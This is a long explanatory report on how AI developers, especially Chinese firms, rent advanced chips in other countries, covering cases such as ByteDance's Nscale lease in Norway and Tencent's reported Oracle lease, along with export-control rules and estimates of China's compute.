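# Offshore computing power and the nationality of AI capability

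## How can a developer use chips in another country?

Offshore compute is computing power that an AI developer uses outside the country where it is headquartered. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centers. A developer working offshore seldom owns the chips. It rents them from another company and uses them by remote access, over a network, without taking delivery of them. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips this way in Southeast Asia, Japan and Europe, including some that US export controls kept them from buying. American laboratories also use data centers abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim said that AI chips, unlike missiles, don't need to be in the user's possession, because the user can connect to them remotely.

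### Training, inference and weights

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are large sets of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that records its strength. Together, the model weights make up the trained model, and people can copy and move them like any other file. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests or do tasks.

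According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some developers do this training on their own hardware and others on a provider's. Inference needs far less compute per answer, but it continues for as long as people use the model. "Reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have increased the amount of compute it needs.

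A single chip has too little memory for the training and would take too long. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), a simulation study from the fiber manufacturer Corning, puts current language models at around a trillion weights, trained on some ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers therefore split the model across many chips. They also make several copies of the split model and give each copy a different share of the data. After every step, the copies exchange their proposed corrections to the weights, and the next step normally starts only when all of them have finished. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the chips as advancing in lockstep and says that conventional training assumes fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

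Large training runs are fragile because their chips work in lockstep. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta and elsewhere, found that at 100,000 chips something breaks every 18 minutes. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, so the cluster did useful work only 44% of the time. The engineers raised that figure to 80% by letting healthy copies of the model keep training while the broken one recovered. Their cluster filled several neighbouring buildings, and a message between chips in different buildings took 30 times as long as one within a single rack. A developer therefore needs a large block of chips in one place, or in a few places with very good links, and that block may be in another country.

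### One rental from start to finish

A rental begins when a company buys servers with AI chips in them. The buyer may be a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these four and Meta together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers. The buyer may also be a neocloud, a newer and smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Computer Weekly describes neoclouds as clouds built from the outset for AI work that needs many chips, whereas older clouds served general computing.

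A developer can help finance chips it will never own by committing to rent them. According to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, its customers mostly sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which commit them to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. These contracts last about five years on average, and CoreWeave borrows against them to build. The company grew from 10 data centers at the end of 2023 to 43 at the end of 2025.

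The owner then has to house the servers. It can put up its own building or use co-location, in which a landlord leases out floor space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Owning, building and using a site can also be split among companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a planned Norwegian site that a joint venture would own, the British neocloud Nscale had agreed to build, and OpenAI and Microsoft would use. If the site is outside the country where the chips were made, they cross a border at this stage, usually only once.

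The developer then signs a contract, either directly or, often, through a subsidiary, which is sometimes in a third country. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), much of the capacity that Chinese customers have reserved in Southeast Asia is on terms of five to seven years. Some customers take "bare metal", servers with little or nothing installed, and set up their own software, while others pay for a managed service. Nothing physical changes hands in either case, although payments may cross borders for years.

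The engineers can then log in from their home country. They send commands and training code over the network, then the training data, and receive progress reports. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can already monitor and limit how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not look at what customers are computing, though they have the technical means to do so.

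When training ends, the developer can leave the weights where they are or copy them to its home country, with or without deleting the original. If the developer keeps renting the site for inference, the site receives users' requests and sends back answers, perhaps millions of times a day. The chips stay in the building and still belong to whoever bought them, however often data and weights cross the border.

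### The hard drives in Malaysia

A developer can fly its data to chips abroad instead of sending it by cable. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, that would be about 2,400 chips, far fewer than the largest training runs use. The engineers loaded the data, planned to build the model there, and later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (its weights).

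The company flew the drives in because it estimated that sending the data over the internet could take months. Eighty terabytes would take about 18 hours on a steady 10-gigabit-per-second connection and about 74 days at 100 megabits per second. The estimate therefore implies a slow connection, and it doesn't show that a better-connected company would need to fly drives. The return load was only 500 gigabytes, which would take about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second.

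The preparation took more effort. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they expected to have trouble making major changes once the data had left the country. They split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs; a year earlier, the drives had all gone in one piece of luggage. The developer had used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began stricter checks on who was using the chips, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the parent.

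Huang and Lin relied on people involved in the plans and on a corporate registry document. Malaysia's trade ministry did not confirm the story but was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, though it considered circumventing export controls illegal.

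### Seven parties, possibly seven countries

The Malaysian case involved an American chip designer, a Chinese developer, a Singaporean tenant and then a Malaysian one, and a Malaysian site. An offshore rental also involves other parties.

| Party | Part in the arrangement |
|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the chip and sells it; most often Nvidia, in the United States |
| Chip maker | Manufactures the chip; for Nvidia mainly TSMC, in Taiwan |
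| Chip owner | Buys the servers and rents them out |
| Data center operator | Runs the building, with its power, cooling and security |
| Contracting tenant | Signs the rental contract, often as a subsidiary |
| Developer | Trains or runs the model and uses what comes out |
| Host country | Has the data center on its territory |

One company can have several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns them, operates data centers and develops models. The roles can also be split among companies in several countries. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes a rental in which American-designed chips in Norway, owned by a British company, served a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese parent. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports the number of chips as 2,304, citing the Financial Times.

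### Which work tolerates distance

The distance between people and the chips they use hardly matters for most purposes. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 10,000 kilometres of cable add a twentieth of a second each way. Nobody supervising a weeks-long training run will notice that delay, and neither will most people waiting a few seconds for a chatbot's answer. Tan judges remote compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models, for intelligence analysis and for most commercial uses. The exceptions are applications such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which need chips on site. Being close to users still has some commercial value. CoreWeave keeps most of its data centers near large cities and advertises their short delays.

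Distance between chips that share a training run is a much harder problem. With the simplest method and home internet connections, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Dedicated fiber helps enormously, but researchers disagree about its limits. In its study, Corning, which sells fiber, simulated training across two data centers up to 1,000 kilometres apart. It warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the share of time the chips spend working.

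Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is more optimistic. It cites an Nvidia test that trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, and it sketches a far larger run across 23 American sites linked by a 4,800-kilometre network. Epoch AI calculates that the network would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most 5% to training time. The slowdown would be small because each step of so large a run would take about five seconds to compute, making a delay of 0.024 seconds negligible.

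The sketch, however, requires each link to carry 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. That much fiber would be harder to find under an ocean than to lay beside American highways. For now, a developer that trains abroad has good reason to keep the whole run at one foreign site, or a few neighbouring ones, rather than split it between there and home. Some newer kinds of work, such as generating artificial training data or having a model make many practice attempts at a task, are easier to split because groups of chips can do most of the work separately and pool the results afterwards.

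### Why developers go abroad without being forced to

If distance from the chips matters so little, a developer can choose among countries. Electricity is probably the strongest reason to compare them. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect loads of 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. A conventional data center takes 24 to 36 months to build, and one made of prefabricated units can arrive within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. The wait for power can therefore be longer than construction, and cheap land with no prospect of a grid connection is no use to anyone in a hurry. Glomfjord, a small Norwegian town inside the Arctic Circle, has a 30-megawatt AI data center that runs on hydroelectricity.

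Price also matters. Blackridge Research's *Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in Largest Series B Funding Round* repeats the company's sales claim that its cheap renewable power lowers customers' bills, and the principle is sound enough. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that training runs are so long and so large that even moderate regional price differences add up to significant sums. The same paper gives chip scarcity as a reason to treat clusters in several regions as one pool, since a job that would queue in one place can start sooner in another.

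Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data center capacity in 2025, equal to London and Frankfurt combined, according to the property company Jones Lang LaSalle. Chinese developers went to Southeast Asia for more than one reason. Techzine, summarising a Financial Times report, puts access to restricted Nvidia chips first, but adds that demand for training was outgrowing what China's own infrastructure could supply. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia is therefore not necessarily there to get around an export rule.

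### Two ways to assign a nationality

Many parties in many places are involved, so anyone assigning an AI capability to a country has to choose which party to go by. There are two main candidates.

The headquarters test assigns a chip, customer or capability to the country where the developer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. US export rules have used a version of this test since October 2023. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes those controls as based on headquarters, so that they cover Chinese cloud companies' data centers outside China.

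The location test assigns a chip or a capability to the country where the chip is physically located. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a global census of public cloud infrastructure that uses this test. The census sorts countries by the AI chips they host into a "Compute North" equipped to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run it, and a "Compute Desert" equipped for neither.

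For ByteDance's rented chips in Norway, the headquarters test gives China and the location test gives Norway.

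## Where and how have Chinese companies rented advanced chips?

ByteDance's rental in Norway is the best-documented case because part of the paperwork is public. Nscale, the British neocloud that rents out the chips, applied to list its shares in New York, which required it to file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The other rentals are known mostly from newspapers, especially the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, which often relied on anonymous sources. Reporters with good contacts can be right that a contract exists but wrong about the number or model of the chips. Secondhand accounts of their stories sometimes disagree.

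### From the A100 to Blackwell

Chinese companies were renting advanced chips within months of the first broad US limits on AI chip sales, imposed in October 2022. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on a US trade blacklist, was renting time on Nvidia's A100, one of the first chips the limits covered. The Information reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, the use of Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia were also willing to take Chinese customers.

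According to Tan, at least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The figure doesn't show how many of them gained access or how many chips they used.

Two U.S. decisions in spring 2025 gave Chinese companies more reason to rent. In April, the Trump administration extended its embargo to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In May, it withdrew the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have restricted overseas leasing. Operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

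The rentals reported since then are larger, and most involve newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the A100 and H100, includes the B200 and B300. The GB200 and GB300 are modules that join two Blackwell chips to a general-purpose processor. The five rentals below have the fullest public descriptions, but only the description of the Norwegian one is based on filings.

| Tenant | Provider | Host country | Chips | Price | Timing | Basis |
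|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale (UK) | Norway | 2,304 B200 | About $24m in 2025 | Loan for the chips signed June 2025 | Filings; press for the link to ByteDance |
| INF Tech | Indosat (Indonesia) | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | Not public | Reported November 2025 | Press |
| Tencent | Datasection (Japan) | Japan | 15,000 B200 | $1.2bn | December 2025 | Press |
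| Tencent | Oracle (US) | Several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model not public | About $7bn over five years | Signed 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent | Nscale (UK) | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Part of about $3bn | Planned; reported December 2026 | Unnamed sources |

The Oracle lease accounts for about four-fifths of these chips, so any judgement about the scale of the named deals depends heavily on one newspaper report.

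### ByteDance and Nscale in Norway

In the prospectus it filed on 18 September 2026, Nscale reported revenue of $33.0 million for 2025 and warned investors that it depended on a small number of customers, without naming the largest. That customer's name was in a supporting document, a $105 million loan agreement with Macquarie Bank as agent, which the parties first signed on 12 June 2025 and restated on 22 September 2025. As Dina recounts, the loan finances 2,304 B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, and the agreement refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

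Neither document mentions ByteDance. On 23 September 2026, the Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and reported that Spring had brought in nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales the year before. Morales puts the share at 73%, or about $24 million of the $33 million. The documents therefore record the chips, the site and the tenant's legal name, but the tenant's nationality comes from the newspaper's reporting. No account of the deal mentions a denial by ByteDance, which did not immediately respond to questions about it in November.

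Nscale could depend so heavily on one cluster of moderate size because it was very young, having split off from a cryptocurrency-mining business in early 2024. In the first half of 2026 its revenue rose to $140.6 million. Its largest customer, again unnamed, provided 52% of that, or about $73 million, three times what Spring paid in all of 2025. If that customer was still Spring and it rented only the Glomfjord chips, it would have paid over $7 an hour for each, far above ordinary rental rates. So either Spring was also renting Nscale chips elsewhere, or the largest customer had become another company.

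*Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Macquarie, the lender, required Nscale to monitor how its Chinese-owned tenant, Spring, used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. The bank was demanding these checks more than a year before the US government required a licence for the rental. How thoroughly Nscale carried them out is not public.

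The Financial Times identified the suppliers of Glomfjord's servers as Aivres and Kaytus, both subsidiaries of the Chinese technology group Inspur. The US Commerce Department has put Inspur on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, over allegations that Inspur supplied the Chinese military. Neither subsidiary is on the list. Nscale disclosed in a November 2026 filing that it was reviewing its ties to a blacklisted company, which it did not name.

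### Nscale's other Chinese leases

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, about ninety times its 2025 revenue. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels the story a rumour, its category for reports from credible outlets that rely on unnamed sources or leaks. That label fits the total and Tencent's share of it, but the filings support the existence of a ByteDance lease, though not its full extent.

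According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), ByteDance leases capacity in Iceland as well as Norway. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Nscale site in Indonesia. If the Financial Times's sources were counting GB300 modules, which contain two AI chips each, Tencent would get about 12,000 AI chips. Nscale has also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but the two companies do not appear to have reached an agreement.

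Chinese tenants gave Nscale most of its early revenue, but they make up a small part of its order book. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), an account of the prospectus, puts the total value of Nscale's contracts at about $103 billion. Three billion dollars would be about 3% of that total, while the American laboratory Anthropic accounts for $45 billion. Nscale expects its largest customer's share of revenue to fall below 20% in 2026, as the bigger contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic get under way.

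### Tencent in Japan and Southeast Asia

Tencent has the largest reported rentals. In December 2025 it struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200 chips, according to Tan. The Financial Times identified the provider as Datasection, a small listed company in Tokyo. The price comes to $80,000 per chip for the whole contract. The deal covered more than six times as many chips as ByteDance's Glomfjord rental.

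Tencent's lease with Oracle is several times larger still. According to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Tencent had signed a five-year lease in 2026 for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia. Tencent was paying about $7 billion, roughly 30% of it upfront, for what was its largest overseas lease with an American cloud provider.

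Neither Tencent nor Oracle had confirmed the deal at the start of October 2026, according to *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease* (Holloway, 2026). Tencent's accounts show that it was paying in advance for a great deal of computing power, which is consistent with the deal, but they do not show that the supplier was Oracle. Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 rose 176% on a year earlier to 53 billion yuan, and advance payments for AI compute were a main cause, according to *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Cash flow for the quarter was negative by 13.8 billion yuan, the first negative figure in more than a decade. Tencent's chief financial officer attributed this to heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for compute.

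The companies have not disclosed which chips Tencent is renting, but the price offers a clue. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years is $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour if the chips are available around the clock. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, estimates that this is 43% below standard rates for the H100, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80 an hour. The Japanese contract would have to run for nearly six years to match Tencent's yearly price per chip.

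The low price makes it risky to assume that all the chips are Blackwells, but it doesn't prove that they are old, since a customer that orders 100,000 chips and pays $2.1 billion in advance can expect a discount. Some may not be Nvidia's, because Oracle also rents out AMD chips. Nobody can confidently convert the lease into computing power without knowing which models it covers, because 100,000 A100s would provide only a fraction of the computing power of 100,000 B200s.

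Tencent's chips are in several data centers, so the lease may give it a few large clusters rather than a single cluster of 100,000 chips. Tencent's executives have said that the company's new compute will go first to training bigger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to running them. Tencent's cloud business could later sublet the capacity to users anywhere.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

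In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were training their most advanced models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, the companies were leasing the capacity from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Unlike the Oracle story, these reports give no size or price, but they explain better what the rented chips are for.

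Summaries of that story differ on which chips the companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20. Tom's Hardware mentions H100- and A100-class chips, though it does so when describing what the rules allowed. The stronger chips seem more likely, because Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China and a company renting abroad could get something much better, but neither summary is conclusive.

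Chinese companies that train models abroad use foreign chips for the heaviest single piece of work, the initial training, and domestic chips for much of what follows. Once training is finished, a company can copy the weights to China and run the model on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's. Those chips already handle a growing share of the work of answering users. Private data about Chinese users has to stay in the country, so any further training on it must happen in China, even if the original model was trained in a Malaysian data center.

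The share of training that takes place abroad is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports only that the models were allegedly trained "at least in part" on offshore Nvidia chips, but Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied primarily on Southeast Asian chips for their most advanced models. The operators who spoke to the Financial Times know who their tenants are and how demand has changed, but they may not know which models those tenants are training. ByteDance has also reportedly rented from Oracle in Malaysia, though neither company has published the terms.

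Chinese companies own some of the data centers they use in the region. ChinaTechNews reports that ByteDance and Alibaba both have extensive data center operations in Southeast Asia. Owning a data center there does not help a Chinese company buy restricted chips, because the US rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered. The company can still fill its data center with permitted hardware and rent restricted chips from a non-Chinese owner nearby.

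### INF Tech in Indonesia

Smaller Chinese companies also rent advanced chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported the arrangement in November 2025 and traced the hardware from Nvidia to Aivres, the Chinese-owned Inspur subsidiary that later appeared among Nscale's suppliers, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat.

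Tan doubts that access on this scale matters much. He thinks 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a leading model (train it further for a particular purpose) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest American training runs, but it underestimates what a well-run small cluster can do. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months, according to its technical report, and the H800 is much weaker than any Blackwell used for AI training. A cluster like INF Tech's, or ByteDance's in Glomfjord, could have trained V3 in less time. V3 was among the best open models in the world in late 2024, though it was no longer close to the frontier by late 2026.

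### How the contracts are built

Renting by the hour suits a company with an occasional need, but one that wants thousands of the newest chips usually has to reserve them for years. Tan describes reservations of five to seven years as common for Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, and Tencent's contract with Oracle runs for five. By the end of a five-year contract, the chips will be several generations old, and the tenant will have paid for them even if better ones became available.

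Prepayment makes the commitment riskier for Tencent. Its reported 30% prepayment would come to about $2.1 billion. The money helps Oracle, whose free cash flow has been negative for several quarters because of its spending on AI. But if a government orders Oracle to stop the service in the second year, Tencent will already have paid for part of the third, and its chance of getting that money back depends on the contract's terms on changes in the law.

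The Glomfjord deal is an example of a neocloud installing capacity for one tenant. Nscale used Spring's contract to obtain a $105 million loan, much as CoreWeave does with its customers' contracts. The loan is about $45,600 per chip. Nscale later used a similar method for a larger loan. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* describes a loan backed by the chips, to pay for systems that customers in Europe had already contracted to use. Nscale can draw the money in stages as it installs the hardware.

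A neocloud with little cash can grow very quickly this way, but it then depends heavily on its tenants. If Spring had to leave Glomfjord, Nscale would still have the chips and the debt. With AI chips in short supply, it would probably find another customer, though perhaps at a lower price. The owner of a single-tenant site can also easily tell who is using the chips, whereas in a large shared cloud thousands of customers come and go on the same hardware.

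The company that signs the contract is often a subsidiary outside China. Large multinationals contract through local subsidiaries for ordinary reasons of tax, banking and law, so a Singaporean signatory does not prove concealment, but it does make the customer harder to recognise. An investor could have read all of Nscale's loan agreement without learning that the customer was Chinese. The unnamed developer that flew its data to Malaysia went further, using a Malaysian company that seems to have existed mainly to hold the contract, whereas Spring appears to have been a known part of ByteDance's group.

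### Where rental ends and diversion begins

As far as anyone has shown, all these deals were lawful when they were made. Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were perfectly legal under US law and not clandestine. In a lawful rental, the seller delivers the chips to an owner and a country that the export rules allow, and the chips stay there. Diversion means sending chips to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow. Shipping servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen without a licence is diversion, and so is buying them through a front company for a Chinese owner, even if they never leave Malaysia.

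Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell legal chip rental from evasion of export controls. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion.

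There was good evidence for the purchases and the investigations, but the report did not prove the allegation that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia could check on its visits whether the servers were still in the building, but counting them would not reveal who had really paid for them or who controlled the company that owned them. If Megaspeed was an independent business with Chinese tenants, it was doing much the same as Nscale. But if it was buying on behalf of a Chinese owner, the purchases would have needed a licence wherever the chips ended up.

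Some buyers want their own chips badly enough to pay smugglers high prices for them. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by November 2026. A Chinese company that could lawfully rent the same chips had little reason to pay that much unless it feared losing access or could not let its data leave the country. Tighter limits on renting may therefore push some customers towards smugglers, although a rack or two of smuggled chips would not replace a lease like Tencent's.

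### The rush of November 2026

Nvidia had begun to limit the rentals before the US government acted. On 9 November 2026 Downing reported that Nvidia's partners faced a quota under which 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese. The quota would be a supplier's condition on its customers, without the force of law. Its effect depends on what the 51% measures. If it measures revenue, Nscale would have missed the quota by a wide margin in 2025, when 73% of its revenue came from Spring. Oracle has so many other customers that it could rent 100,000 chips to Tencent and still meet the quota easily. The burden would fall on small neoclouds that had built their business around one Chinese tenant.

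Nvidia has the leverage to enforce such a condition, because a neocloud that loses its allocation of new chips has little left to sell. But its motives are mixed. Nvidia owns more than 5% of Nscale in non-voting shares and had agreed to invest another $1 billion through convertible notes or more non-voting shares. It earns money when Nscale buys chips for a Chinese tenant, but it stands to lose if the rentals prompt the US government to impose harsher controls.

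Chinese companies were meanwhile trying to reserve capacity while they still could. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), published on 12 November, cites three unnamed people who described fears that a spying controversy involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict remote access. Some companies had contacted data center operators about reserving chips. A major Chinese cloud provider, which the three people would not name, had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity. Smaller laboratories were considering approaching the big rental companies in Southeast Asia.

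"Rush" may be too strong a word, because the three people described discussions and enquiries, and none reported a signed contract. There was little time to sign one before 16 November, when the US government issued a rule requiring a licence for such rentals. The rule gave data centers that already had Chinese customers 90 days to obtain one. Moonshot, another Chinese AI laboratory, cancelled a $150 million rental in Indonesia after the rule came out. Nscale now has to apply for permission to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, Bloomberg reported on 19 November, and may not get it.

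## How much does Chinese AI depend on chips rented abroad?

China owns so few of the world's AI chips that renting even a modest number abroad adds a lot to the computing power it can use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, or a little over 1 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and other estimates suggest that the two together are larger than the Chinese stock it counted.

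### What China owns

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count all of China's chips by how China obtained them. He estimated 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from abroad, 904,000 made in China and 452,000 smuggled in. The first two categories total 1.36 million. This is more than Epoch AI's figure, mainly because Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, while Zakaria also included smaller Chinese chipmakers, such as the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu.

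Official Chinese data suggest a similar scale. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2025, measured at 16-bit precision. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, so this is roughly the capacity of 800,000 H100s at their rated speed.

H100-equivalents undervalue some of these chips, because the unit measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s before the US embargo of April 2025, and these count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet the H20 moves data in and out of memory so quickly that Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at inference. The unit may overvalue Huawei's chips, since it is unclear how close they come to their rated speed in practice.

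Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one of which starts from indictments and news reports of about 280,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of those. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

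Epoch AI then guesses what share of smuggling is discovered, with a central guess of a quarter and a range of 10% to 80%. This guess affects the result, about 530,000, more than any other choice. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. Both estimates are higher than Zakaria's 452,000, largely because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

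Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's page *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The page also estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in China, twice the share that Chinese companies lawfully own. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, since adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise those companies' share to about 8.5%.

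### What China rents

Two researchers have published figures for rented chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents at least 670,000 H100-equivalents and at most 9 million. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million sold worldwide and subtracted those sold to China or to companies that don't rent chips out, which left 16 million. Subtracting those used by the leading American laboratories left 11 million, and examining the less well-known owners reduced that to 9 million. The lower limit comes from journalists' reports of rentals.

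The ceiling is the most China could rent, so it is a poor guide to how much the country actually rents. Renting all 9 million would take over half of the world's AI compute and leave nothing for other customers to rent. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. But those reports include only rentals that journalists have discovered, so it is safer to treat 670,000 as a floor than as a best guess.

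King's best-known claim is that even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be increasing China's total by over 60%. That share is 670,000 of 9 million chips, or about 7%. Chinese companies own about 1.05 million chips by Epoch AI's figures, so renting another 670,000 would add 64%. But that total excludes the 660,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China. With those included, the same rentals would add only 39%.

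Zakaria's estimate of rented chips is higher, at 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many thousands of times and tallies the results. The inputs were a range of possible sizes for each known overseas cluster serving Chinese companies, and a multiplier to account for unreported clusters. The biggest variable was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

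A single site in Johor can be big enough to change the national total. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images, that one campus there had 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, up from 282,000 in January. Neither the owner of the chips nor the share that Chinese companies rent is known. If Chinese companies rent most of the campus, it alone would provide nearly as much computing power as King's lower bound for all their rentals worldwide. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents.

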